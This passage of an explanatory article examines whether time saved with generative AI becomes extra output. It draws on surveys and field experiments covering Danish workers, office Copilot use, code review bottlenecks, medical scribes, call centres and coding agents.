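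Interviews suggest why people leave this time out. Abou Khamis, Assal and Matrawy (2026), in *Unanticipated Effects of Generative AI on Expertise Pathways and Performance Perception*, spoke to 14 system administrators and other IT professionals. One said that building a data workflow would take him three or four days by hand, but that AI gave him the code and the steps in 15 to 30 minutes. This compares a finished workflow with a first draft. He also said that in complex environments he had to explain the context to the AI repeatedly. Abou Khamis and colleagues found that people judging productivity tend to see the fast draft and overlook the testing and correcting that follow.

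### When a colleague pays for the time saved

The report writer could save more time by not checking. Each report would then take her 2 hours, so she would save 20 hours a week instead of 10. But suppose the colleague who uses her reports needs an hour and a half to find and fix the mistakes in each one, because he doesn't know the sources as well as she does. He would lose 15 hours a week, so together they would save 5 hours, half of what they would save if she did the checking.

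A survey about AI could easily miss this. She would report saving 20 hours, but he might report nothing, since he never used AI and his 15 hours would look like ordinary work.

Researchers at Stanford and the coaching company BetterUp call this kind of material *workslop*, their term for AI-generated content that "masquerades as good work" but does little to advance the task. In a survey by Hinds and colleagues, 77% of workers had corrected or redone AI-assisted work in the past month, and 30% did so at least weekly. In the same survey, 41% said they sometimes handed over AI-generated work that they couldn't explain if asked.

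Cleaning up AI-assisted work and switching between tools seem to take most people fairly little time. Each clean-up took about 20 minutes, and the two activities together came to only 0.2 hours (12 minutes) a week, compared with over two hours for supervising AI output. But 17% of those who used AI for at least half of their work time cleaned up AI-assisted work daily, at 23 minutes each time, which adds up to nearly two hours a week.

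It is also unclear how much of this is due to AI, because people passed on careless work before chatbots existed and the survey has no figure for how long colleagues spent fixing it then. Some of the work people corrected may have been their own. In the report, the 69% of AI users who admit to at least one kind of careless behaviour include people who used a tool their employer hadn't approved, even if they checked every line it produced.

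A survey of time spent correcting AI mistakes can't include mistakes that nobody noticed. In 2025, lawyers suing Walmart filed a motion that cited eight cases an AI tool had invented. The legal team hadn't caught the error, so they spent no time correcting it before filing.

### What Danish workers did with the time

Humlum and Vestergaard provide the best evidence on time that goes into other tasks. With Statistics Denmark, they surveyed workers in 11 occupations where chatbots should be especially useful, including software developers, accountants, journalists, office clerks and teachers. They invited 115,000 people in late 2023 and again in late 2024, and got about 25,000 complete responses each time. The second survey covered 7,000 workplaces. Statistics Denmark drew the sample from official registers, so the economists could link each person's answers to monthly records of pay, hours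 and occupation.

In the 2024 survey, people who had ever used a chatbot for work saved 3.0% of their working hours on average, or about 72 minutes in a 40-hour week. The average was 6.1% for marketing professionals and 5.6% for software developers, but only 0.7% for teachers.

These are rough figures. Workers said how often they used chatbots and chose a range for the time they saved on each day of use. The economists picked a number within each range, so someone who used a chatbot once a week and saved between 15 and 60 minutes counts as saving 37.5 minutes a week, or 1.6% of their working hours. They treated any saving over an hour as 90 minutes, so nobody could be counted as saving more than 19% of an eight-hour day. The economists also could not use the surveys to check whether workers guessed correctly.

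About three quarters of users reported saving some time. Of these, 85% said they used it for other tasks, 29% for more of the same task, 7% for breaks and 6% for leisure. People could choose more than one answer, and the percentages show how many people chose each use, not how much time they spent on it. But if the answers are even roughly right, measuring only how much more people do of the task that AI speeds up will miss most of what they do with the saved time.

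That doesn't tell us whether the other tasks were worth doing. Humlum himself asked "Is the marginal task I'm shifting my work toward a productive task?", as Tangermann, in *You’ll Spit Take When You Hear How Little Time Workers Are Saving*, reports. Employers often leave this decision to the worker. In a survey by the consultancy BCG (2026), 66% of frontline employees who regularly used AI said they got little or no guidance on what to do with the time it saved. More than half didn't put it into strategic work. (Of course, answering a customer's email can be more valuable than something a consultant would call strategic.)

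Some uses of saved time also raise output only later, if at all. In the survey by Hinds and colleagues, 38% of workers put saved time toward learning new skills, which may raise their output next year but not this week.

### Tasks that exist because of AI

Some Danish workers also took on entirely new tasks because of chatbots. The share was 8% among users whose employers did nothing to promote chatbots, and about 17% where employers encouraged chatbots, paid for them or provided training. Workers who saved more time were also more likely to report new tasks.

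Humlum and Vestergaard asked people to describe these tasks and sorted the answers. About 42% of the new tasks that involved AI were about generating content or ideas, such as prompting a chatbot for marketing copy. Another 35% involved reviewing AI output or making sure people used AI properly. The remaining quarter or so involved fitting AI into the workplace, such as by writing a company's rules for using it.

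Not all of this is extra output. A marketer who produces copy for a product that previously had none has probably added something. A teacher who looks for AI-written homework is trying to restore the confidence schools used to have that students did the work themselves, but she has not taught anyone more than before. Similarly, checking AI output and writing rules for it may well be necessary, but they are extra work created by using AI rather than benefits of it.

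AI also created extra tasks for about 10% of the teachers who had never used a chatbot for work, mostly monitoring and responding to students' use of it. These teachers saved no time with AI, so their net saving was negative. An average that covers only AI users leaves them out, and counting non-users' savings as zero slightly overstates the total net saving.

The extra work of setting up AI may be temporary. Humlum and Vestergaard compare it to the early years of other major technologies, when firms put a lot of effort into reorganising before they saw much benefit. If that is right, some of the saved time is going into reorganisation that should raise output later. So far this is mostly a hopeful comparison, because the survey can't show whether the reorganisation will have that effect.

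### No change in pay or recorded hours

If AI makes people more productive, they might earn more or work less. Humlum and Vestergaard found that chatbot users earned about 9% more than similar non-users if their employer encouraged chatbots, and about 4% more if it didn't. But both gaps existed before ChatGPT came out in November 2022, so chatbots can't have caused them, and simply comparing users with non-users wouldn't show the effect of chatbots.

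The economists therefore compared changes over time:

effect of chatbots = change for users − change for non-users

This method, *difference-in-differences*, removes any constant gap between the two groups. It works if both groups would have changed by the same amount without chatbots. Users' earnings had been growing slightly faster even before ChatGPT, so the main estimates also allow for a separate trend.

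Two years after ChatGPT's release, the estimated effects on earnings and recorded hours were close to zero. The confidence intervals rule out average effects larger than 2%. The result was the same for daily users and for people who said they saved more than an hour on each day of use. Total hours at workplaces that encouraged chatbots also did not change relative to other workplaces. The estimates for single occupations are much less precise, so a moderate effect in one occupation could have gone unnoticed.

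The method would also miss an effect that raised or lowered everyone's pay by the same amount. But when the economists asked directly, 99.5% of non-users and 97.7% of users said chatbots hadn't affected their earnings.

Users were more likely to have changed occupation, often to a better-paid one. The earnings of those who switched grew 12 percentage points faster than those of other employed Danes. But people often change jobs because the new one pays better, so this difference isn't an estimate of AI's effect on their earnings.

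An earlier version of the paper, *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (2025), estimated an average time saving of 2.8%. It used records up to June 2024 and ruled out average effects on earnings and hours larger than 1%. The 2026 version extends the records to December 2024 but rules out only effects larger than 2%. The interpretation changed more than the numbers did. Humlum and Vestergaard first emphasised how little chatbots had done to the labour market, but in the 2026 version they argue that a lot is changing inside workplaces before it shows up in pay or hours. Both versions rely on the same two surveys, so the second doesn't independently confirm the first.

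### Why output could still have risen

The Danish study didn't measure output, so its results don't show that AI produced nothing. Its data on firms' finances ended in 2022, before chatbots could have had much effect.

Recorded hours are a poor measure of how people use the time they save. The report writer could use her ten spare hours in many ways, but her recorded hours would change only if she worked a shorter week. The Danish result is therefore decent evidence that users didn't turn the whole 3% saving into shorter official hours, because a 3% fall would exceed the 2% limit. It doesn't help us distinguish between the other possible uses of the time.

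Pay isn't a much better measure of output, because employers don't have to share the gains. In the 2025 version, Humlum and Vestergaard estimated that only 3% to 7% of workers' productivity gains ended up in their earnings. If every saved hour became output, a 3% time saving would raise output by about 3.1%, and workers who received 7% of that gain would see their pay rise by 0.2%. The study can't distinguish that rise from zero, so its result is consistent with all of the saved time becoming output or none of it.

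(The 3% to 7% estimate treats reported time savings as real productivity gains. If workers overstated their savings, employers may have shared more of a smaller gain.)

A better test would link the same surveys to what firms sold and what they bought from suppliers after 2022. Even that could miss improvements in schools and government offices, which don't sell most of what they produce.

### Better reports, same count

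The report writer might also spend her ten hours making the reports better. In the survey by Hinds and colleagues, 47% of workers said they put saved time toward improving quality. In Denmark, 53% of chatbot users said the tools had improved the quality of their work, ranging from 32% of teachers to 70% of marketing professionals.

Workers may not be good judges of whether AI has improved the quality of their work. Hinds and colleagues point out that typos and clumsy sentences used to warn readers that a piece of work might have bigger problems. AI removes these signs without necessarily fixing anything else, so a worker who sees a polished draft may conclude that the report is better when only the writing is smoother.

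Having someone else grade the work helps to measure changes in quality. In 2023, Shakked Noy and Whitney Zhang published an experiment in *Science* with 453 college-educated professionals, who did short writing tasks typical of their jobs. Those randomly given access to ChatGPT took 40% less time, and graders rated their texts 18% higher on average. At that speed, they would finish 67% more texts per hour (1/0.6 = 1.67). If a text with an 18% higher grade were also worth 18% more, the gain per hour would be 97% (1.18/0.6 = 1.97). Counting only the texts would then leave out almost a third of the gain.

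However, the grades don't measure what anyone would pay for these texts, and nobody had to rely on the texts afterwards. The tasks were also short and self-contained, so participants needed much less background information than someone writing about their own company's accounts.

People can't always use the time they save with AI to improve their work. The 2025 experiment with illustrators also measured both time and quality, and the gain was mostly in time. Extra work on the AI-assisted pictures soon stopped improving them, so many artists finished early and average quality barely rose.

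A count can also make output look too high. If the report writer produces 13.3 reports but each is worth a quarter less than before, together they are worth the same as her original ten.

Prices can sometimes show how much an improvement in quality is worth. Suppose she sells her reports for $160 each and spends the ten saved hours improving them. She could offer clients a choice between the old version at $160 and the better one at $192. A client who picks the better one must think the improvement is worth at least $32. If all ten do, her weekly sales rise from $1,600 to $1,920, and her output is up 20% although she still writes ten reports. She might still have earned more by using the time to write another 3.3 reports, which would have brought in $533 instead of the $320 from the improvements, if she could have found buyers for them.

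If all her rivals also use AI to improve their reports, competition may keep the price at $160. Clients then get a better report for the same money, but the improvement doesn't show up in anyone's sales. Letting clients choose between the old and new versions would still reveal what the improvement is worth, but few businesses have a reason to keep selling the old one. The comparison also works only if clients can recognise a better report, which is hard if the main improvement is fewer hidden errors.

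Most reports written inside a company have no price. Her employer could instead track, for example, how many questions readers send back or how many mistakes they find. If each report has five readers and the better version saves each of them ten minutes, ten reports save 500 minutes, or just over eight hours. That is less than the ten hours she spent, so the improvement is worthwhile only if the reports also lead to better decisions or her readers' time is worth more than hers.

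## When another step or limited demand holds output back

Even a worker who wants to turn every saved hour into output may be unable to, because her work has to pass through someone who is already busy or because nobody needs more of it.

### Ten approvals a week

Suppose the report writer wants to write all 13.3 reports a week that AI makes possible, but her manager has to approve each one. Each approval takes him 2 hours, and he has only 20 hours a week for it, so clients still receive 10 reports a week.

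If she keeps writing 13.3 reports a week anyway, the pile on his desk grows by 3.3 a week. After 12 weeks, 40 reports are waiting, and a new one waits four weeks before he gets to it. Clients get the same number of reports, only later, so she may as well slow down.

Output here is the number of reports she can write or the number he can approve, whichever is smaller. If he had time to approve 12, output would rise to 12 and the pass-through would be 0.6, because 2 of the 3.3 possible extra reports would reach clients.

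### Part of the work or the slowest stage

A different formula applies when one person does every step. Let *p* now stand for the share of working time that AI speeds up (rather than the pass-through), and let *k* be how many times as fast that part becomes. Output is then multiplied by

1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*k*)

Computer scientists know this as Amdahl's law. Suppose the report writer spends half of the 4 hours per report on drafting and half on research. If AI makes drafting twice as fast, *p* is 0.5 and *k* is 2, and the formula gives 1.33 times the original output, or 13.3 reports a week.

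| Drafting speed | Hours per report | Reports she can write | Reports her manager approves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 4 | 10 | 10 |
| Twice as fast | 3 | 13.3 | 10 |
| Ten times as fast | 2.2 | 18.2 | 10 |
| Instant | 2 | 20 | 10 |

Even instant drafting would only double what she can write, because the research takes as long as before. The same arithmetic applies to whole economies. *AI in Science* (Agrawal, McHale and Oettl, 2026) cites a calculation by the economist Chad Jones that infinite automation of all cognitive labour, roughly a third of GDP, would raise output by only 50%. The formula gives the same 50% when *p* is one third and *k* is infinite.

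The last two columns differ because she can move her time from drafting to research, but can't use it to do her manager's work. If the two of them could do each other's work, they could pool their 60 hours a week. Each report would take 5 of those hours instead of 6, so they could finish 12. Amdahl's law therefore describes what a team could produce if its members could do each other's work, and it overestimates output when they can't.

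### More candidates or better ones

Agrawal and colleagues divide scientific research into four stages and multiply their productivities:

research productivity = α × β × γ × δ

In the paper's model, research productivity is the product of four stages: finding a question (α), having an idea (β), designing something to test, such as a candidate drug (γ), and testing it (δ). A weak stage lowers overall productivity, which is why the paper warns about bottlenecks. But a weak stage is less limiting here than in a model where the slowest stage alone determines output. If AI doubles γ, research productivity doubles, however poor δ is.

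Whether AI multiplies output depends on what it improves. Suppose a laboratory can test 100 molecules a year and one in 50 works, so it finds two drugs. If AI suggests ten times as many molecules of the same quality, the laboratory still tests 100 and finds two. If AI suggests better molecules, so that one in 25 works, the laboratory finds four.

In drug discovery, AI can screen billions of candidate molecules, but clinical trials still take more than ten years and cost about $2 billion, according to *AI, Innovation, and Economic Growth* (Oettl, 2026). Oettl concludes that the bottleneck has moved to validation.

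So the report writer won't get more reports through her manager's review by writing faster, but she might by making them easier to check.

### Where the checks fall

Demirer, Horton and colleagues (2026), in *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work*, look at how many checks a process needs. In their model, making a product takes a fixed series of steps, all of them necessary. A person can do a step by hand, or have AI do it, check the result and try again until it's right. AI can also do several steps in a row, and then the person checks only the last one. That saves checks, but a failure at any step spoils the whole chain. If one attempt costs the person *t* hours of prompting and checking, and AI succeeds at the steps with probabilities *q*₁, *q*₂ and so on, the expected time is

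*t* / (*q*₁ × *q*₂ × …)

In one of their examples, a job has four steps. Two of them suit AI fairly well. Each takes 8 hours by hand (the units are arbitrary). An attempt with AI takes 6 hours and succeeds 70% of the time. The other two steps take 6 hours each by hand, and AI usually fails at them.

Giving AI a single suitable step isn't worthwhile, because it takes 6/0.7, or 8.6 hours, which is longer than doing the step by hand. But if the two suitable steps come one after the other, AI can do both before anyone checks. That takes 6/(0.7 × 0.7), or 12.2 hours, instead of 16, and cuts the whole job from 28 hours to 24.2, a saving of 13%. If the same four steps are ordered so that a difficult one separates the two suitable ones, the person does everything by hand and saves nothing.

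The model also implies that AI can improve for a while with little effect, until it becomes reliable enough to make a longer chain worthwhile. A company that sees no benefit this year might see a sudden one later, even if its view of AI hasn't changed.

Demirer and colleagues checked the model against data on which tasks people use AI for. AI use clustered in neighbouring steps more than expected by chance, and it was less common in processes whose suitable steps were scattered. These findings are fairly good evidence for their account of where people use AI, but not for any effect on output. The model also assumes that whoever checks the last step always notices a failure, which seems optimistic.

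### What office workers could change on their own

*Shifting Work Patterns with Generative AI* (Dillon, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025), the largest experiment on ordinary office work, found time savings where workers could act alone. It covered 7,137 workers at 66 large firms between September 2023 and October 2024. A random half got Microsoft 365 Copilot, which adds AI to Outlook, Word and the video-meeting program Teams. Most of the researchers work for Microsoft, but they measured behaviour from the software's records instead of asking workers how much time they had saved.

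Workers had been spending 11.7 hours a week on email. Access to Copilot cut this by 1.3 hours on average, and by an estimated 3.6 hours, or 31%, for people who used it in at least half the weeks. They replied to about as many conversations as before.

| Effect of regular use, per week | Before | Change | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hours on email | 11.65 | −3.56 | 0.44 |
| Hours on email outside working hours | 2.19 | −0.83 | 0.13 |
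| Hours in Teams meetings | 5.22 | +0.19 | 0.11 |
| Hours in Word | 1.63 | +0.24 | 0.21 |
| Documents completed | 0.76 | +0.065 | 0.049 |

Time in meetings didn't fall, even though people used Copilot most in Teams. A worker can change how she handles her inbox on her own, but shortening a meeting requires other people to agree. If AI notes mean that one of six participants needs only 45 minutes of an hour-long meeting, it still lasts an hour unless the other five agree to shorten it. She can still join late or leave early, and workers with Copilot were very slightly more likely to do so.

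Another possible explanation is that AI makes meetings more useful, so people might hold more of them, which could cancel out any time saved. Dillon and colleagues found few changes in the kinds of meetings people attended, so they lean towards coordination as the explanation. I think they are probably right about meetings, but coordination doesn't always stand in the way. Workers finished documents they wrote with colleagues in about nine days instead of twelve, while documents they wrote alone took as long as before. AI may help people keep up with each other's edits.

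The number of completed documents is weak evidence either way. The 95% confidence interval for regular users runs from a 4% fall to a 21% rise, so the study could have missed a fairly large increase. *Early Impacts of M365 Copilot* (Dillon, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025), a companion report, reports that workers with access created modestly more Word documents. Neither result shows whether anyone needed the documents.

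The experiment also could not test what happens when a whole company has AI. For the median worker, only about 12% of close colleagues had Copilot. Results were similar for people who had more colleagues with Copilot, but even in that group an average of only 37% of close colleagues had it, which may be too few to change how a team runs its meetings.

About a quarter of the time saved on email was outside regular working hours. Some of it probably gave workers more free time in the evening, which no measure of output would count.

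### Code waiting for review

Software companies record when work starts and stops waiting, so they can provide the direct evidence on waiting that the Korean surveys lacked. A developer proposes a code change in a *pull request*, which a colleague normally reviews before the change becomes part of the product.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) analysed 196,212 pull requests at a mid-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. Most of the researchers were at Carnegie Mellon or Stanford, and the company supplied data but took no part in the analysis. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer told engineers to use AI to double their merged pull requests within a year.

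By April 2026 the company was producing 3.1 times as many pull requests as in early 2025, with only 1.5 times as many people reviewing them. Each reviewer's load had doubled. He and colleagues compared pull requests of similar size by the same author in the same month, and found that those labelled as AI-written waited about 15% longer for a first human review and then took about 20% longer to get through it. (The label wasn't random, so some of these changes may have been harder to review for other reasons.)

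Changes that got a proper review, meaning at least one comment from a person, waited longest. Before the surge, 90% of these were finished within about 63 hours of work starting. That time rose to 114 hours at the peak and was still about 73 hours in 2026.

Finished changes per engineer roughly doubled because the company reviewed less of the work by hand. If reviewers had been a fixed bottleneck, the number of finished changes would have stopped growing when they ran out of time. The share of pull requests that any human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a human comment fell from about 39% to 21%. The share reviewed by AI rose from about 19% to 84%.

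So the limit was partly a decision about how carefully to check. It is less clear whether relaxing it was wise. Developers didn't have to undo a larger share of changes afterwards, but He and colleagues point out that this measure misses many defects, as well as code that will be difficult to maintain.

Reviewers at a large software company describe similar pressure. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (Newman, Bird and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 2,590 developers there. Among those who could compare, 56% said keeping up with reviews had become harder since AI-assisted coding arrived, and 22% said it had become easier. Of these developers, 47% said they now failed more often to review as thoroughly as they wanted, and 19% said they failed less often. One developer said impatient colleagues "want an approval, they don't want a review".

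In the survey, 68% of those asked said AI had made their reviewing faster, but people who used AI for reviews found it no easier to keep up than people who didn't. The most overloaded reviewers may be the most likely to try AI, or AI may not help enough. The survey can't separate these explanations, and only about 9% of the people invited gave usable answers.

### From written code to used software

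Review is only one of the steps between writing code and having software that people use. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) followed more than 100,000 developers on the code-hosting site GitHub. AI tools, up to and including agents that work on their own, raised the number of *commits*, or saved sets of changes, by 180%. But the same developers started only 50% more projects and published 30% more releases, according to MIT Sloan.

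Part of that drop could come from how commits are counted, since an AI agent may save its changes more often than a person would. The economists attribute the drop mainly to human bottlenecks. They estimate an *elasticity of substitution* of 0.25 between AI and human effort, a measure of how easily one can replace the other. At zero, the scarcer of the two limits output, as with the manager's approvals. At 1, output depends on the two multiplied together, as in the model of science.

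To get a feel for 0.25, suppose AI and human effort matter equally, and write *A* and *H* for each relative to its starting level. A standard production function then gives

output = (½ × *A*⁻³ + ½ × *H*⁻³)^(−1/3)

If *A* grows to 2.8 and *H* stays at 1, output rises by 24%. Even unlimited AI effort would raise it by only 26% unless people also did more. The same growth in *A* to 2.8 would add nothing at an elasticity of zero and 67% at an elasticity of 1. The equal weights are made up, so the result may be close to the 30% rise in releases only by coincidence, but the example shows how a large increase in one kind of effort can produce only a modest increase in output.

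The economists also found that the number of new apps had risen moderately in four large app marketplaces, but total app use hadn't. Faster reviews wouldn't increase use. If people already spend as much time on apps as they want to, a new app mostly takes users from an old one.

### When there is no more work to do

Demand limits a support desk's output even more firmly. Suppose a desk has ten agents who each work 40 hours a week, and it gets 1,200 calls a week that last 15 minutes each. The agents spend 300 of their 400 hours on calls. If AI cuts each call to 12 minutes, they spend 240 hours but still answer 1,200 calls, because the number of calls depends on how often something breaks for customers.

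The employer can keep all ten agents, who will be idle more often, though callers may get through sooner. Or it can keep eight, who will be as busy as the ten were before. With eight agents, calls answered per paid hour rise from 3 to 3.75, a gain of 25%, but the total number of calls answered stays the same.

Klarna, a payments company, is a real example of the second kind of gain. It said in 2024 that its customer-service bot had handled 2.3 million chats in one month, the workload of 700 agents, and it projected $40 million in additional profit (Hasan, Oettl and Samila, 2025, *From Model Design to Organizational Design*). Most of that profit would presumably come from needing fewer people to answer the same questions.

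A government department with a fixed caseload is in much the same position, unless it has a backlog. Suppose 500 benefit claims arrive each week, staff can decide 500, and 2,000 old claims are waiting. If AI raises capacity to 600, output rises by 20% for 20 weeks, then drops back to 500 once the backlog is gone. An evaluation in the first few months would measure a productivity gain that couldn't last with the same number of staff.

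A business can sometimes create demand by charging less. Suppose competition forces the report writer to cut her price in line with the time she saves, from $160 to $120. If η is the price elasticity of demand (roughly, the percentage by which sales rise when the price falls by 1%), she sells

10 × (4/3)^η

reports a week. If η is 1, she sells 13.3 and stays fully occupied. If η is 0.5, she sells 11.5 and needs fewer than 35 hours to write them. If her clients need exactly ten reports whatever the price, she sells ten and earns a quarter less. This is one reason to expect different results from the same tool in different industries.

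### Doctors' notes and the next patient

Both limits apply in medicine. An AI *scribe* listens to a consultation and drafts the doctor's note. *Implementing Artificial Intelligence in Daily Clinical Practice* reports that in a study of 8,581 American clinicians by Rotenstein and colleagues, those who adopted scribes spent 16 fewer minutes on documentation per eight scheduled hours than they otherwise would have.

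A doctor who saves 16 minutes a day across 20 patients gains 48 seconds after each one, not a free block long enough for another short appointment. To see a twenty-first patient, the clinic would have to shorten every slot slightly and add one at the end, and it would also need a free room and a nurse. A doctor who usually finishes her notes in the evening might prefer to go home 16 minutes earlier.

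Other estimates are of a similar size or smaller:

- In a cohort of 99 providers, time in the records system fell by about 46 seconds per patient, but work in it after hours increased, according to *Quantifying the Expectation-Realisation Gap for Agentic AI Systems* (2026).
- In a group of 3,442 physicians, note-writing fell from 5.3 to 4.8 minutes per visit for scribe users and from 5.0 to 4.7 for non-users, as *Real-World Evidence Synthesis of Digital Scribes Using Ambient Listening* reports. Subtracting the second change from the first leaves 12 seconds.
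- In an emergency department, scribes saved 73 seconds per patient, or about 24 minutes in a shift if the doctor used one for all 20 patients, according to *Ambient AI Scribes and Emergency Department Documentation Burden*.

Doctors don't use AI scribes for every patient. In a randomised trial of 238 physicians at UCLA, those given a scribe used it in only about 30% to 34% of visits, and roughly 15% never tried it. If a scribe saves a minute per note but doctors use it in a third of visits, it saves only 20 seconds per visit on average.

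Only the emergency department would save enough time to make much difference to the number of patients it sees, but that number depends on who arrives and how quickly beds and test results become available.

A simulation of primary care visits came closer to testing whether writing notes faster shortens visits. In *Evaluating the impact of artificial intelligence scribes on clinical documentation*, documentation took up 36.3% of a visit without AI and 11.2% with it, and the time spent on it fell by 69%. If nothing else had changed, visits would have been about 25% shorter. They were somewhat shorter on average, but the difference could have been due to chance. Doctors may have used the time to talk to the patient, which would improve the quality of the visit without shortening it.

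### Civil servants with 26 spare minutes

The British government tried Microsoft 365 Copilot with 20,000 civil servants in the last three months of 2024. Participants reported saving an average of 26 minutes a day, according to the Government Digital Service's findings report of June 2025. That is nearly 6% of a seven-and-a-half-hour day, although the estimate has all the weaknesses of self-reported savings.

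The Department for Business and Trade evaluated its own trial of 1,000 licences over the same period. Its users also reported saving time, particularly on writing, but the evaluators found no robust evidence that the department had become more productive. Measuring productivity wasn't a main aim of the evaluation, so they could have missed a gain. It is also unclear what a gain would have looked like, since the government doesn't hold twice as many consultations because a civil servant can summarise the responses in half the time.

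### Changing the process

If clients do want more than ten reports a week, the company has to change how it approves them. The report writer could spend an extra 20 minutes on each report, marking the sources and listing the figures she is unsure of, so that her manager needs 1 hour 40 minutes to approve it instead of 2 hours. She would then write 12 reports a week, and he could approve them all. Or he could let the routine reports, a quarter of the total, go out without his approval, so that his ten approvals a week would be enough for 13.3 reports.

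She can't make either change alone. The first gives her work that used to be his, and the second means that someone has to take the blame when a routine report is wrong. This may be why companies are slow to make them. Brian Elliott of the consulting firm Charter told Peck (2026), in *Companies still don't quite know what to do with AI*, that individuals report gains while their companies see hardly any results. Consultants benefit when companies believe they need a redesign, but his example is fair. He said AI has made it faster to write code, but not to work out what to do with it.

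Both changes have counterparts in software. The developers surveyed by Newman and colleagues found it especially helpful when the code's authors and their tools caught problems before a human reviewer saw it. This is the developers' opinion, and nobody measured whether more work got finished. The company that He and colleagues studied made the second change and finished more work, but it was changing many other things at the same time.

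A larger redesign would change which steps each job includes. In the chained-steps model, each handover takes time because the next person has to learn what was done and why. A company could avoid some handovers by giving one person a longer run of steps, with AI doing most of them. But that person would need the skills to do all the remaining work, and companies have to pay more for people with broader skills. Demirer and colleagues therefore don't predict whether AI will make jobs broader or narrower.

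A proper test would give similar companies the same AI and vary only how they organise their work. Demirer and colleagues mention one such experiment, by Kim and colleagues in 2026 (a different team from the Bank of Korea's). Startups got the same tools and training, but their founders learned different things about reorganising production around AI. Demirer and colleagues cite it as evidence that AI, like earlier information technology, raises productivity mainly when the organisation changes too. This is probably easiest in startups, where a founder can decide to drop an approval step, while a hospital or a ministry may need a change in the rules first.

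## Where faster work did raise output

Several studies counted finished work instead of asking people how much they produced, and found that it increased after AI was introduced. Customer-service agents resolved about 14% more issues an hour, and software developers completed about 26% more tasks. In mathematics, people and AI systems settled nearly a third of the 100 most-discussed open problems within six months. In most of these cases, people already had more work to do and could finish it without waiting long for anyone else.

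### A call centre with suggested replies

In 2023, the economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond published a study of about 5,000 customer-support agents who answered questions by chat for a large software company. The company introduced a tool that followed each chat and suggested replies, which the agent could send, edit or ignore. The tool used a version of GPT-3, a model older than ChatGPT. Agents received it in stages, so the economists could compare those who already had it with those still waiting for it.

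*An Automated Survey of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2023) reports that access to a generative AI tool raised the number of issues agents resolved per hour by about 14%. Beginners and weaker agents gained the most, about a third, while the most experienced agents hardly gained. The tool was trained on past chats, so it could pass on to beginners what good agents already knew.

Resolving 14% more issues per hour means each one takes about 12% less of an agent's time. An agent who used to resolve 16 issues in a shift would now resolve 18. Careless work is also less likely to inflate this measure, because getting rid of a customer quickly doesn't count as resolving the issue.

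The tool didn't increase the number of problems customers had, though. So if every agent became 14% faster, the company would probably cut paid hours rather than resolve more issues, as in the support-desk example in the previous section.

The staged introduction could also make the gain look too large. If agents share one queue and it sometimes runs empty, an agent who works faster with the tool takes chats that a colleague without it would have answered. This raises the first agent's count and lowers the colleague's, so the difference between them is larger than the company's gain. This matters less when customers are always waiting.

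A more recent field experiment at Alibaba, the Chinese online retailer, shows how such a tool can speed up a whole chat. In *Generative AI in Action* (2026), an assistant helped agents identify the customer's problem and propose a solution, mostly at the start of the chat. Agents who had it also replied faster later in the chat, when they no longer had its help. Customers wrote less, so the agents don't seem to have saved time by shifting work to customers.

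### Three experiments with developers

*The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work* (Cui, Demirer and colleagues, 2025) combined randomised trials covering 4,867 developers at Microsoft, Accenture and an unnamed Fortune 100 company. Each company gave a random group of developers early access to GitHub Copilot, which at the time mainly suggested the next few lines of code. Microsoft's trial began in 2022 and the other two in 2023, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Case Studies of How Generative Artificial Intelligence is Changing Work*.

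Developers who used Copilot completed 26% more tasks, measured by pull requests. Only 60% to 70% of those with early access tried the tool, so the average gain across everyone offered it would be smaller, perhaps 17%.

The 26% estimate has a standard error of 10.3 percentage points, which gives a 95% confidence interval from about 6% to 46%, so the true effect could be modest or very large. If the three trials were equally precise, each would have a standard error of about 18 points (10.3 × √3), and a 26% gain in a single trial wouldn't be clearly different from zero. The published version of *The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work* also notes that results varied between companies. There is therefore good evidence that output rose, but the exact figure of 26% deserves little weight.

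These trials counted everything a developer finished over a longer period, while METR's timed individual tasks. Someone who wrote code faster but didn't use the saved time for more work would add nothing to the count, so the 26% already reflects what people did with the time they saved.

But a pull request can contain anything from one corrected typo to a month of work. If Copilot led people to submit their work in smaller pieces, the number of pull requests would rise without more work getting done. Random assignment can't rule this out, because Copilot would have caused the change in habits.

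### What coding agents added

Newer tools can do more than complete a line of code. Cursor, the code editor that most of the developers in METR's study used, added an *agent* in November 2024. A developer describes a change in ordinary language, and the agent searches the project, edits the files and runs commands.

RDEL's *What skills become most valuable when developers work with AI agents?* describes a study by Suproteem Sarkar of the University of Chicago, which used data from 1,000 organisations. According to Plushcap's summary of the study, organisations merged 39% more pull requests after the agent was introduced. A merged change has become part of the product, so this count leaves out code that nobody accepted. It also covers whole organisations, which avoids the problem with the call centre's shared queue.

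Some of the extra work probably came from jobs that teams had been putting off. LeadDev points out that the study's sample requests included reorganising large files, adding documentation and drafting test plans, which often sit in a backlog. Teams presumably put these jobs off because they mattered less than other work, so the 39% increase in merged changes may have added less than 39% in value. Not all of the extra work was of this kind, though, since users asked the agent to write code in nearly two thirds of their first messages.

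Experienced developers were more likely than beginners to accept the agent's code, whereas in the call centre beginners benefited most. Suggested replies can give beginners knowledge they lack, but an agent that changes a dozen files needs someone who can plan the work and recognise a bad result.

Demirer and colleagues followed individual developers on GitHub through several generations of tools from 2022 to 2026. They matched each person who adopted a tool with a similarly active developer in the same week one year earlier, when fewer people had such tools. As a check, they ran the same comparison for coding tools without AI. The size of the effect depended heavily on what they counted:

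| Tools | Lines of code | Pull requests | Releases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autocomplete | +228% | – | +10% |
| Agents that work alongside the developer | +741% | +65% | +20% |
| All tools, including agents that work alone | +1,630% | +150% | +30% |

Lines of code are a poor measure of output here, since an agent can easily write ten lines where one would do. A release is a version the developer has packaged for people to use, so 30% more releases is still a substantial increase in finished work.

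The last column also suggests that most of the increase in releases came from tools that a developer works with directly. Autocomplete and the first kind of agent account for 10% and 20%, which are rounded estimates but leave almost nothing for agents that work alone. Those agents clearly produced more code and pull requests, but by early 2026 developers hadn't turned much of that into additional releases.

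### When accepted code isn't useful code

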